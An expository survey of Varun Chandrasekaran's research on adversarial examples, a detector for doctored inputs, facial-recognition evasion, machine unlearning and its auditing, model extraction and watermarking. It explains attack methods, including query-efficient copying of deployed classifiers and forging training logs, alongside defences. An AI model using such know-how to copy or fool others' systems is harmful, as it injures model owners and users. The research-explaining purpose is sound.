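# Varun Chandrasekaran's research on machine unlearning, machine learning security and the evaluation of language models

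## Chandrasekaran's career and his work on inputs that fool classifiers

Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. His papers, almost all written with co-authors, deal with how an outsider can feed a trained model a doctored input or copy it, and how a model can keep traces of data that a person wants removed.

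Chandrasekaran earned a bachelor's degree at Anna University in Chennai and a master's at New York University, and from 2016 to 2022 he did his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with Suman Banerjee and Somesh Jha. His CV (Chandrasekaran, 2022) lists a stay with Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto from September 2019 to January 2020. Papernot co-wrote eleven of the papers and manuscripts on that CV, including the one that introduced SISA training, which deletes data from a model by retraining only part of it. In August 2022 Chandrasekaran joined Microsoft Research in Redmond as a postdoctoral researcher, where he co-wrote "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", an early study of the language model GPT-4. He also began an adjunct post at Illinois in August 2022, and on an older homepage he announced that he would become an assistant professor there in fall 2023.

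The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign lists him at that rank and says he teaches its computer security courses. According to his own current page, he is in electrical and computer engineering and is affiliated with the computing school. The Chandrasekaran Group's *People* (2025) lists four doctoral and three master's students, whose topics include software security and unlearning in language models.

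### Training a classifier and attacking one

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. If the classifier is a neural network, its answers depend on numbers called parameters, written w. A loss function measures how far the model's answer on an example is from the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible.

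The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The program draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. Each step starts from where the previous one ended, so a single example can influence every later step.

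A model may memorise some of its training examples rather than learn a general pattern from them, so that its behaviour depends on one particular record. Memorisation is a privacy problem because it makes membership inference easier. In membership inference, an attacker judges from the model's response to a record, for instance how confident it is, whether the record was in the training data. One remedy is differentially private training, which the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes as learning that does not rely heavily on individual samples. The survey adds that such training also gives some resistance to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training set.

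An adversarial example attacks a model after training. The attacker takes an input x that the model classifies correctly and looks for the smallest change δ that makes it misclassify x + δ. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, give the example of a handwritten 1 that a classifier reads as a 7 after a slight change to the pixels, while a person still sees a 1. The attacker can find δ by using the gradient, as in training, but keeping the parameters fixed and changing the input to increase the loss. This requires full access to the model ("white-box" access). An attacker without it ("black-box") often computes δ on a substitute model, and the same change often fools the real model too, which researchers call transfer.

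### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Pixel changes of this kind rarely occur by accident. A driving system is far more likely to encounter a bus at an odd angle than a bus whose image has carefully chosen noise added to it. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) looked for failures caused by the more likely kind of change. An earlier version was titled *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*.

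The method describes the scene with a list of numbers θ, which sets the camera angle, the lighting and the corner points of the object's surface. A renderer R turns θ into an image, and the classifier F labels the image. An ordinary attack adds a small change δ to an image x so that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x), while this method adds a small change π to the scene so that F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ)).

To find π by gradients, the search has to get from the loss back to the scene. Differentiating the classifier shows how the loss responds to each pixel. A differentiable renderer supplies the missing piece, namely how each pixel responds when the camera turns a little or a corner point moves. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the two and sums over the pixels:

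gradient with respect to θ = (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ × gradient with respect to the image.

The result shows which way to turn the camera or bend the object. Existing attack algorithms can then run with almost no changes, and Jain and colleagues adapted three of them.

They tested two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on computer models of objects in twelve classes, from airplanes to mailboxes. VGG-16 labelled 98.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 48.5% after the strongest of the three attacks, a version of the Carlini–Wagner method. Changing only the camera angle reduced accuracy to 54.3%, and changing only the objects' corner points reduced it to 89.2%. Changing the lighting had no effect. Thirty people who looked at a sample of the altered images still named the object correctly 98% of the time.

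Jain and colleagues retrained the networks for 20 more passes through the data, with half of the training images replaced by altered ones. VGG-16 then correctly classified 95.0% of the Carlini–Wagner images that had been built to fool the original network, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a percentage point. Its accuracy was 87.9% on new Carlini–Wagner images built to fool the retrained network, which is the better measure of the gain. The gain for ResNet-50 is much less clear. One retrained version correctly classified only 33.1% of new images from another of the three attacks, and the "before" figures printed for comparison match those for VGG-16 to the third decimal, so they may not belong to ResNet-50.

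A cruder search reduced VGG-16's accuracy more than the gradient attacks did. The team rotated each object to five spread-out angles, up to about 43 degrees either way, and kept the worst result, which brought accuracy down to 27.4%. They consider this search wasteful because it needs five tries per image, but their gradient attacks also took five steps, each with its own rendering, so the difference in computation is smaller than it sounds. The gradient method should matter more when a scene has many adjustable properties and trying out combinations becomes impractical.

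The paper also covers object detection, in this case finding and boxing the cars in synthetic street scenes. The detector SqueezeDet's mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and boxing objects correctly, fell from 99.4 to 65.9 when the cars' position, rotation and shape were changed together. Retraining raised it only to 72.8 and lowered the score on ordinary scenes to 84.7.

### Testing a network's layers together

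Retraining helps against failures that someone has already found. Another defence, JTLA (joint statistical testing across layers), leaves the classifier unchanged and checks each input as it arrives. Raghuram and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021, in a paper with Jayaram Raghuram and Chandrasekaran as joint first authors.

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, its representation. The method is based on a guess that an adversarial image, such as a picture of a dog altered so that the network classifies it as a cat, should look odd among the pictures the network normally classifies as cats and fairly normal among pictures of dogs. The detector checks for that combination in four steps.

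1. **Layer statistics.** The detector keeps a set of clean, labelled images and their representations at each layer. For a new image it finds the k most similar stored images at that layer and counts their classes. Suppose that clean images labelled "cat" usually have nine cats among their ten nearest neighbours, and the new one has two. The statistic T = Σ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)) measures the mismatch, where kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and πᵢ is the usual share of that class. T is zero when the counts match the usual shares and grows as they diverge. The detector computes it once for the predicted class and once for every class that might be the true one.

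2. **P-values.** A value of T that is normal in an early layer may be extreme in a late one. So the detector replaces each T with a p-value, the fraction of clean images from the same class whose T is at least as large. A p-value of 0.01 means that only one clean image in a hundred looks this odd, whichever layer it comes from. The method can also compute p-values for pairs of layers.

3. **Combination.** Fisher's method, a classical statistical tool, adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Several mildly suspicious layers can then count for as much as one very suspicious layer.

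4. **Decision.** The score is the logarithm of a ratio. On top stands the best combined p-value among the classes that the network did not choose, and below it the combined p-value for the class that it did choose. An image that fits another class well and its own label badly scores high. The operator sets the threshold on clean images, for instance so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of them.

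Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but tests on successive layers of one network are dependent. Raghuram and colleagues tried two alternatives without this assumption and found that Fisher's method did as well or better in most cases. Testing pairs of layers improved detection very little. Using all the layers instead of only the last one improved detection of some attacks. For the weakest setting of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, on photographs of house numbers, average precision was 0.74 with all the layers and 0.63 with only the last. Average precision is 1 when a detector ranks every altered image above every clean one.

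With all layers in use, the detector scored about 0.96 on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, for both house numbers and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. PGD images were much harder to detect, with scores of 0.74 and 0.77. JTLA beat five rival detectors in almost all of the main comparisons on these two collections. The team set it up without any adversarial images, whereas two of the rivals needed some for training. One of those two was better at detecting images that belong to none of the classes, helped by sample outliers that a real operator would probably not have.

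Detectors have often failed against attackers who know about them, so the team also designed an attack that tries to shift the neighbour counts. JTLA mostly kept its lead. On handwritten digits, however, the version that uses Fisher's method got much worse as the alterations grew, while a version that treats all layers as one joint measurement remained effective. The attacker knew everything about the network but only part of the detector, and might not know the threshold, for example. The results therefore don't show what an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could do.

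### Altering a face before upload

Both of those papers treat adversarial examples as faults to find or catch. *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses them to protect the privacy of people in photos. The system slightly changes a person's face in a photo before they post it, so that a social media platform cannot identify them correctly. The paper appeared at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium in 2021.

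Face recognition services usually convert each face into a point in an abstract space, where photos of the same person lie close together. A new photo gets the name of the nearest cluster. Face-Off aims to move a photo's point away from the person's own cluster, or towards someone else's, while changing the picture as little as possible. Filters and other features that only need to detect a face still work. Since the platforms do not disclose their models, the system computes the change on substitute models, then amplifies it so that it is more likely to work on the platforms' models too. More amplification gives more protection but makes the change more visible.

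Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested altered photos on the commercial services Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++. In August 2018, strong enough alterations pushed the match confidence below 0.5 on all three, with Face++ needing the strongest. The same images still worked, to varying degrees, when the team sent them again in August 2020. Both rounds used pictures of one actor, Matt Damon, altered to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio. A further test covered six celebrities. They also found that for some people, including members of minorities, even heavily altered photos did not fool the services.

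A user study with 423 participants tested whether people would post such pictures. In the study, 330 participants rated prepared images, either a portrait or a scene in which the face was a small part, and the other 93 uploaded their own photos. For the portrait, 40% had no problem with posting at least one altered version. Most accepted the altered scene at every strength except the highest. Nearly all of the privacy-conscious participants who uploaded their own photos agreed to post the altered versions.

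The amplification in the rating study ranged from 1.4 to 2.4. In the test with six celebrities, at an amplification of 1.8, the right person was still among a service's top three candidates in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the service and settings. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have used the same substitute model, but it suggests that the alterations people found acceptable gave weak protection against a service that returns several candidates.

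A year later, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raised a more basic objection. Users alter a photo before posting it and can't change it once someone has copied it, while whoever builds the recognition system can wait for better technology. The objection was aimed at Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that poison training data. A user posts altered photos, and a system that a company trains on them should then fail to recognize new, unaltered photos of that user.

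At first, an ordinary model misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, against 8% for unprotected ones. After the researchers trained a model on images they had run through the tools, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. Waiting for newer recognition models also defeated the tools. An updated version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a newer recognition model, and LowKey failed against a face recogniser built on OpenAI's image model CLIP. Switching to a better tool did not protect users whose older photos a company already had.

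The argument about poisoned training data does not apply to Face-Off. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues list Face-Off among the evasion methods, outside their main argument, because it alters the photo that the system has to recognise. In that setting, they write, the person altering the photo has the advantage and can adapt to whatever system is in place. Face-Off also makes no assumption about what the platform trains on.

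Face-Off can stop a platform from tagging a face on the day of upload, but if the platform keeps the photo, it may run next year's model over the same file. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on general image classifiers and found that alterations computed against leading models of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones. Face-Off's two-year test is evidence that alterations can keep working, though it covers one pair of faces, and the services may not have changed much in between. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call improving recognition models the most significant limitation of their work. They responded that making a model robust to altered faces lowers its accuracy. In their experiment, training on altered faces lowered accuracy on normal ones from 60% to 48%, but a recogniser that starts at 60% is a weak stand-in for a commercial one. Radiya-Dixit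 and colleagues found that pairing a robust model with an accurate one avoids most of that loss.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 on related methods support the objection. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) ran several earlier alteration methods against current commercial services and found that most of the altered photos again scored above the match threshold. It concludes that updates to the services had made the older protection "only temporarily effective". *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) notes that diffusion image generators can also remove protective noise from a picture. New alterations can still fool the services, but they don't protect photos already posted. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports high match scores with the wrong person on Face++ and on Aliyun, a Chinese service.

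*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) questions how the field measures success, including which version of the image a test uses and what score counts as a match. Face-Off does fairly well on the first point, since Chandrasekaran and his colleagues put the altered face back into the full photo and checked that the effect survived compression. But they applied a cut-off of 0.5 to all three services, although Face++ sets its own threshold from case to case. Their results understate the protection where a service requires a higher score than that to declare a match, and overstate it where a service accepts a lower one.

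## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Altering a photo before upload does not protect data that a company has already used to train a model. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people ask for the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a company's database does not remove its influence on a model trained on it. Machine unlearning means changing the model to remove that influence.

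The obvious way to remove a person's record is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. The new model is trained without the record, so there is no need to work out the record's influence. But every request, or every batch of requests, then requires a full training run. Simply subtracting the record's contribution doesn't work, because in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) a record used early on affects every later step.

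Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, looked for a method that gives the same guarantee with less computation. Chandrasekaran was one of six student authors who contributed equally. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Their definition of unlearning therefore requires that training with a record and then unlearning it give the same distribution of possible models as training without it. Differentially private training does not meet this definition, because it limits each record's influence but cannot reduce it to zero without preventing the model from learning anything.

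### SISA training

Their method is SISA training, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated. Suppose a company randomly divides 100,000 training records into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange gradients or parameters, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard.

Within each shard, the company splits the records into ten slices of 500. It trains a model on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint, then continues training on slices 1 and 2 together and saves another, adding one slice at each stage until the last stage covers all ten. To classify a new input, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote or averages their confidence scores.

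Now someone asks the company to delete a record in slice 8 of one shard. The checkpoint after slice 7 was trained without that record, so training can restart there. The company removes the record, trains on slices 1 to 8, then 1 to 9, then 1 to 10, and replaces the later checkpoints. The other 19 models stay as they are.

If every stage gets the same number of passes, a deletion in slice r out of R means repeating this share of the shard's training:

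1 − r(r − 1) / (R(R + 1)).

Removing a record from slice 8 of 10 requires repeating 49% of the shard's training, or about 2.5% of the work of training all 20 models. Removing one from slice 1 requires retraining the whole shard. Averaged over all positions, ten slices leave 70% of the shard's training to repeat, and even an unlimited number would leave two thirds, so most of the saving comes from the shards.

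That saving shrinks when a company handles requests in batches. K random requests affect 20(1 − 0.95^K) of the 20 shards on average, which is about 8 for ten requests and 18.5 for fifty. At fifty, SISA saves little over retraining everything. If the company has to act on each request as it arrives, SISA keeps its advantage, because the alternative is fifty full training runs.

Bourtoule and colleagues calculated how much faster SISA, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, would be than retraining one model on all the remaining data. The speed-up was 4.63 times for Purchase (shopping records), 2.45 times for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 1.36 times for ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Most of the difference comes from the number of deletion requests rather than the difficulty of the tasks. There were 8, 18 and 39 requests respectively, about 0.003% of each dataset,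 and by the formula above, sharding alone would give speed-ups of roughly 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2. The team counted the records to process again instead of timing the deletions, after checking on smaller runs that training time grows in proportion to the number of records.

The difficulty of the task affects accuracy much more. On Purchase and SVHN, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, though with more shards the loss exceeded five. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. With 20 shards, each ImageNet model trains on only about 64 photographs per class. Averaging confidence scores instead of counting votes narrowed the average gap across the ImageNet tests from 16.14 to 11.77 points.

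Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet helped more. The team trained it further on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than one point and ordinary accuracy by about four. This works only if nobody asks to have data removed from the ImageNet training, which SISA did not cover.

Slicing also takes disk space because it saves one checkpoint per slice in each shard, which comes to 200 in the example and 1,000 in the experiments. The paper lists storage on Google Cloud at $0.026 per gigabyte per month, compared with at least $0.25 an hour for a graphics processor. ResNet-50, the network used for ImageNet, takes roughly 100 megabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would cost less than $3 a month to store. Running the finished system may cost more, since every prediction requires 20 models instead of one.

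A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can group those people's data in a few small shards, instead of assigning it at random. The team simulated this for a firm in three countries, where people in one country were up to ten times as likely to make a request as people elsewhere. Grouping reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on SVHN was 94.4%, against 95.7% with equal shards. The team also warns that grouping could make a model's predictions less fair, because the people it disadvantages may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

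### Undoing part of the training

A company that has already trained one large model in the usual way can't use SISA without retraining from scratch. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing parameters so that the model resembles one retrained without the record. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021), which Chandrasekaran co-wrote, works out how much of a record's influence such an adjustment can remove with little computation.

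Two training steps are enough to show the difficulty. Let g(w, x) be the gradient of the loss for a batch x at parameters w, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The first step goes from w₀ to w₁ = w₀ − ηg(w₀, x₀). The second step uses the gradient at w₁, which is approximately

g(w₁, x₁) ≈ g(w₀, x₁) − ηH₁g(w₀, x₀),

where H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for batch x₁. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first batch thus turns up again inside the second step. For t steps the expansion becomes

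w_t ≈ w₀ − η Σ g(w₀, xᵢ) + Σ f(i).

The first sum treats every batch as if it had acted on the starting model, so their order makes no difference. The terms f(i) contain all the effects of earlier batches on later steps.

To remove a record x* from the first sum, the owner adds (ηm/b) · g(w₀, x*) to the final parameters, where m is the number of passes through the data and b is the batch size. This takes a single gradient computation but leaves the record's effects on the f(i) terms. Removing even the largest of those effects would take at least 1/b of the computation of the original training, so with a batch size of one it would take at least as much as training again.

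Thudi and colleagues measured what remains by the verification error, the distance between the adjusted parameters and those of a retrained model. Calculating it requires the retrained model, which defeats the purpose, so they derived a substitute from the neglected terms. This unlearning error is

e = η² · ‖w_t − w₀‖ · σ · (t − 1)/2,

where ‖w_t − w₀‖ is the distance the parameters moved during training and σ is the average over the steps of the largest singular value of the second-derivative matrix, a measure of how sharply the loss curves. Longer training and larger movements make a model harder to unlearn from.

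Based on the formula, the team also changed training by adding a penalty on the standard deviation of the model's raw class scores, which keeps the final parameters closer to the starting ones. For the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty reduced the unlearning error by 23%, but accuracy fell from 77.1% to 74.5%. The strongest reduced the error by 91%, but accuracy fell to 34.7%. For DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews, the unlearning error fell from 85.1 to 8.9 and accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

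As the team varied the penalty, the unlearning error and the verification error rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.998. However, the task was easy. The team removed the first batch of a training phase, and in many runs that phase began from a model that had already trained on the whole dataset, including that batch. Those runs measured the removal of one later use of the data, not the removal of everything the model had learned from it.

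The team also found that closeness to a retrained model was a poor guide to privacy. With another unlearning method, the correlation between verification error and a membership inference score was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

### Unlearning with adversarial examples

*AMUN* (Adversarial Machine UNlearning; Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) focuses on the model's behaviour. A model retrained without a deleted image responds to it as it does to any other image outside its training data, usually with less confidence than it has on its training images. AMUN tries to produce the same drop in confidence.

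For each image to delete, the method uses the PGD attack to search within a small distance for an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies. If the attack fails, the method doubles the distance and tries again. It then trains the model for a few more passes on the adversarial examples with their wrong labels. Suppose the deleted image shows a cat and the model classifies the altered copy as a dog. Training on the original as "cat" and the copy as "dog" forces the model to separate two almost identical images, which lowers its confidence about the original. The extra training hardly changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, because the model already predicted the wrong label for the copy. Giving the original a wrong label does much more damage because it contradicts what the model has learned about cats.

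The standard version of AMUN uses the deleted images, with their correct labels, in this extra training. A person who has withdrawn consent might reasonably object to that, regardless of how the resulting model behaves.

In the main test, the team compared AMUN with six other methods for removing a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images from a ResNet-18. They then used RMIA, a recent membership inference attack, to try to tell the deleted images from images the model had never seen. A score of 50 means the attack does no better than chance. They tested each method both with access to the remaining training data and with only the deleted images.

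| Method | Attack score, all data available | Test accuracy (%) | Attack score, deleted images only | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, for reference | 50.00 | 94.33 | 50.00 | 94.33 |
| AMUN | 50.18 | 93.45 | 52.24 | 91.67 |
| SalUn (random labels, selected parameters) | 50.88 | 93.06 | 61.09 | 94.47 |
| ℓ1-sparse fine-tuning | 51.21 | 91.55 | not applicable | not applicable |
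| Random labels | 51.33 | 92.17 | 61.85 | 94.45 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 52.08 | 92.21 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Wrong labels taken from an attack | 57.85 | 93.04 | 61.41 | 94.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 60.96 | 93.39 | 49.78 | 5.09 |

AMUN's lead over SalUn is small when all the data is available and large when only the deleted images are, though in that case AMUN loses almost three points of accuracy. Gradient ascent, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues credit to *Unrolling SGD*, either left the images easy to recognise or ruined the model.

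Even this strong attack identifies training images poorly. It scored only 64.17 on images that were certainly in a retrained model's training data, so the whole range between "remembered" and "forgotten" is about 14 points. An average near 50 can also hide a few unusual images that remain easy to recognise. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) describes pitfalls in existing scores based on membership inference. AMUN's result is good evidence that it withstands this attack, but does not guarantee that it would withstand a better one.

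### Checking that a deletion took place

SISA's guarantee holds if the company really retrains the shard. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest company and suggest that regulators could audit its code. But a dishonest company could save money by skipping the retraining and still claim that it had deleted the record.

Inspecting the model would not expose an owner who falsely claims to have removed a record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which Chandrasekaran did not co-write, show that training with and without a record can lead to the same parameters, up to a tiny error. An SGD step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. The owner can therefore replace each batch in the training log that contains the record with another that would have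 moved the parameters in nearly the same way. The forged log then describes a training run without the record, although the model has not changed.

They tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each training step they tested, they drew many random batches without the chosen record and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew the replacement batches from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. Larger batches made forging easier, as their mathematical analysis predicts, because averages over more examples vary less.

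A model's owner could therefore use a forged log to defeat a check based on proof-of-learning, a record of a training run that lets a verifier repeat its steps. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop thieves who have only the finished model, but the owner also has the complete log. The experiments tested forging separate steps on a small network, and a stricter verifier might still catch a forged log.

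Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can prove only which procedure it ran, and that definitions based on closeness to a retrained model are wrong. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so, because the forged log leaves the record as exposed to membership inference as before, and an honest owner still has reason to reduce that exposure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that outsiders generally can't audit a comparison with a retrained model, and proposes a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs instead.

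*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the company prove cryptographically how it trained the model and removed data. When it trains the model, it must prove that the model came from a particular dataset by an agreed algorithm. When it deletes a record, it must prove that it ran the agreed unlearning algorithm and give the user a separate proof that the record is no longer in the training set. The proofs must also cover every later update, because otherwise the company could delete the record and then add it back.

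The scheme uses SNARKs to verify the computations. These are short proofs that a verifier can check much faster than by repeating the work. It also uses hash chains, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, to help prove that a record has stayed out of the training data since the request. Eisenhofer and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

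They found that verifying a deletion adds little work to verifying the training. The company still has to prove the training, which takes more work, and the team tested only linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. A company could also put the same data back under a fake user's name, which the team leaves outside the scheme. If the agreed algorithm is an approximate one, the proof shows only that the company ran it, not that the record's influence is gone. A proof about the new model also doesn't stop the company from keeping a copy of the old one.

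### Language models

AMUN's experiments cover only image classifiers, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues leave open whether the idea would work for language models. SISA would in principle work on any model trained by gradient descent, but the ImageNet results suggest that splitting the data could reduce accuracy for a model that needs a lot of it. It is also harder to define one person's data in text. A name and address may appear on hundreds of web pages spread across all the shards, so one request could require retraining every model.

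Even full retraining may not remove the information a person wants removed. Removing a document's influence, which some researchers call "untraining", is a different task from removing a fact or an ability. If a model was trained on ten articles that mention someone's illness, retraining it without one of them satisfies the definition of exact unlearning, yet the model may still describe the illness. The company would need to find and remove all ten, and perhaps other texts from which the model could infer the illness.

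Exact unlearning can also reveal the data it removes. Someone who has the models from before and after the deletion can look for passages to which the old model assigns a much higher probability than the new one does. Those passages are likely to come from the deleted text. The retrained model may be harmless by itself, but if the developer published the old model's parameters, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

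## Protecting a model from copying and proving how it was trained

Many companies keep a model's parameters private on their own servers and charge for each prediction. A customer can still copy the model by sending it inputs, collecting the answers and training a new model on them, which researchers call model extraction. The customer avoids the cost of gathering and labelling data, and can also use the copy to prepare adversarial examples against the original.

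### How many questions a copier needs

If the service returns exact scores, copying a simple model takes only algebra. A linear regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that returning scores and other extra information made many commercial services easy to copy. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018, presented at USENIX Security in 2020), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues asked how well someone can copy a model when the service returns only a label.

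Their answer comes from active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose a model labels numbers between 0 and 1 as negative below a secret threshold and positive above it. A copier who asks about 0.5 learns which half contains the threshold, then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Ten questions narrow the threshold to 1/1,024 of the range. A learner given random examples needs some of them to fall very close to the threshold, which takes on the order of 1,000 examples for the same precision. For a precision ε, the number of chosen questions grows with log(1/ε) and the number of random examples with 1/ε. A similar gap exists for linear classifiers with many inputs, under some assumptions about the data.

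Some active learning algorithms generate their own inputs instead of picking from a pool of real ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an attacker can use any such algorithm to copy a model (an extraction attack) with the same number of queries. The attacker has to know what type of model it is but needs no data.

They tested this on linear classifiers and used 900 queries to copy one that read handwritten digits from 64 inputs. With both sets of parameters scaled to length 1, the copy's were within 0.0001 of the original's. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the copy would cost nine cents. Copying a classifier for breast cancer data took 400 queries, compared with 970 for an older method that also needed noise-free answers.

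The team then turned to kernel support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. The attack trains a rough local copy, generates random inputs and sends the service only the one the local copy is least sure about. On four datasets this took between 48 and 1,001 queries, compared with between 901 and 11,301 for the method of Tramèr and colleagues. Accuracy was about three to four points lower on three of the four datasets, though the team calls it comparable.

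Decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests, were harder to copy. On the two largest tasks the attack needed about 244,000 and 255,000 queries, about 13 times as many as the earlier method, which relied on extra information from the service. These results don't support the claim in *ALDEN* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from AI systems that look up documents, that the study showed this kind of sampling dramatically reduces the queries needed for trees. On a small survey about steak, the copied tree was right 73.1% of the time and the original 52.1%. If both figures come from the same test cases, the two trees disagreed on at least a fifth of them, so the copy did not match the original closely. The team also worked out a version of the method for random forests, which combine many trees.

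A service could try to confuse copiers by giving some wrong answers. If it flips each label with a fixed probability ρ below one half, the copier can repeat every question and take the majority answer. If q queries are enough without noise, the team proved that

8q/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

are enough with it, where δ sets the accepted chance of failure. The argument assumes that the service decides afresh each time whether to flip the label, even for a repeated question. An algorithm designed for noisy answers needed far fewer repetitions. With 40% of the labels flipped, it copied the digit classifier in 36,546 queries, or $3.65. Honest customers would meanwhile get a wrong answer two times in five.

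A defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues adds the most noise near the decision boundary, where an active learner sends most of its queries. The service prepares a family of accurate models and draws a new one for each query. These models agree on most inputs but disagree near the boundary, so the answers there are nearly random. The active learning attacks failed against this defence, but a simpler attack with random inputs succeeded. It took up to 10,000 queries ($1 at Amazon's price) to reach an error of 0.1 and about ten million ($1,000) to reach 0.001. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still consider noise that depends on the input the most promising defence.

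They did not test deep neural networks, where it is much harder to work out what each answer rules out. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that published successes against complex models mostly reflect data the copier already had. Some attacks reportedly needed only one or two thousand queries, yet researchers in active learning, who face nearly the same problem, report less impressive results. This objection does not apply to the nine-cent copy, because that copier started with no data.

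### Recognising a copy

If a model's owner can't prevent others from copying it, they may still be able to recognise a copy. One way is to use a watermark, an unusual behaviour that the owner trains into the model. For example, the owner adds a small white square to images of a handwritten 1 and trains the model to label them as 9. An independently trained model would almost never do this, so a suspect model that does is probably a copy.

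This works if a thief takes the parameters, but extraction usually removes the watermark, because the copier sends ordinary digits and never sees how the model responds to a white square. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is more than 1. As a watermark, the model also answers 1 whenever the second input is −1, which never happens in normal use. A copy trained on the model's answers to normal inputs learned nearly the right rule, answering 1 when 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ > 1, but it answered 0 on the watermark. In a small network trained on digits, the team also found that watermarked and ordinary images activated different neurons.

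The team, which included Chandrasekaran, therefore trained networks to represent watermarked images in the same way as genuine images of the target class. If the same neurons handle the marked 1s and the real 9s, a copier who learns to recognise 9s picks up some of the watermark too. The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how well the two groups mix:

S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

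Here the xᵢ are the N representations at one layer, j runs over the other members of xᵢ's own group, and k runs over all the other points in both groups. The temperature T sets how much near points count compared with distant ones. If the groups form separate clusters, almost all of a point's near neighbours belong to its own group, so the ratio is close to 1 and S is close to 0. Mixing the groups raises S. On batches that contain watermarked images, training minimises

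ordinary loss − κ × (sum of S over the layers),

which rewards mixing. A larger κ makes the watermark harder to lose but costs accuracy.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it watermarked inputs and counts how often it gives the chosen label. A t-test compares this rate with the rate for a model without the watermark, which the team set at chance, or 10% with ten classes. If the suspect model gives the chosen label more than 23% of the time, 30 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. At 18.74%, the lowest average in the experiments, it takes just under 100 queries. An owner who tests many models would want a stricter level, since at 95% the test could wrongly flag up to one in twenty models that weren't copied.

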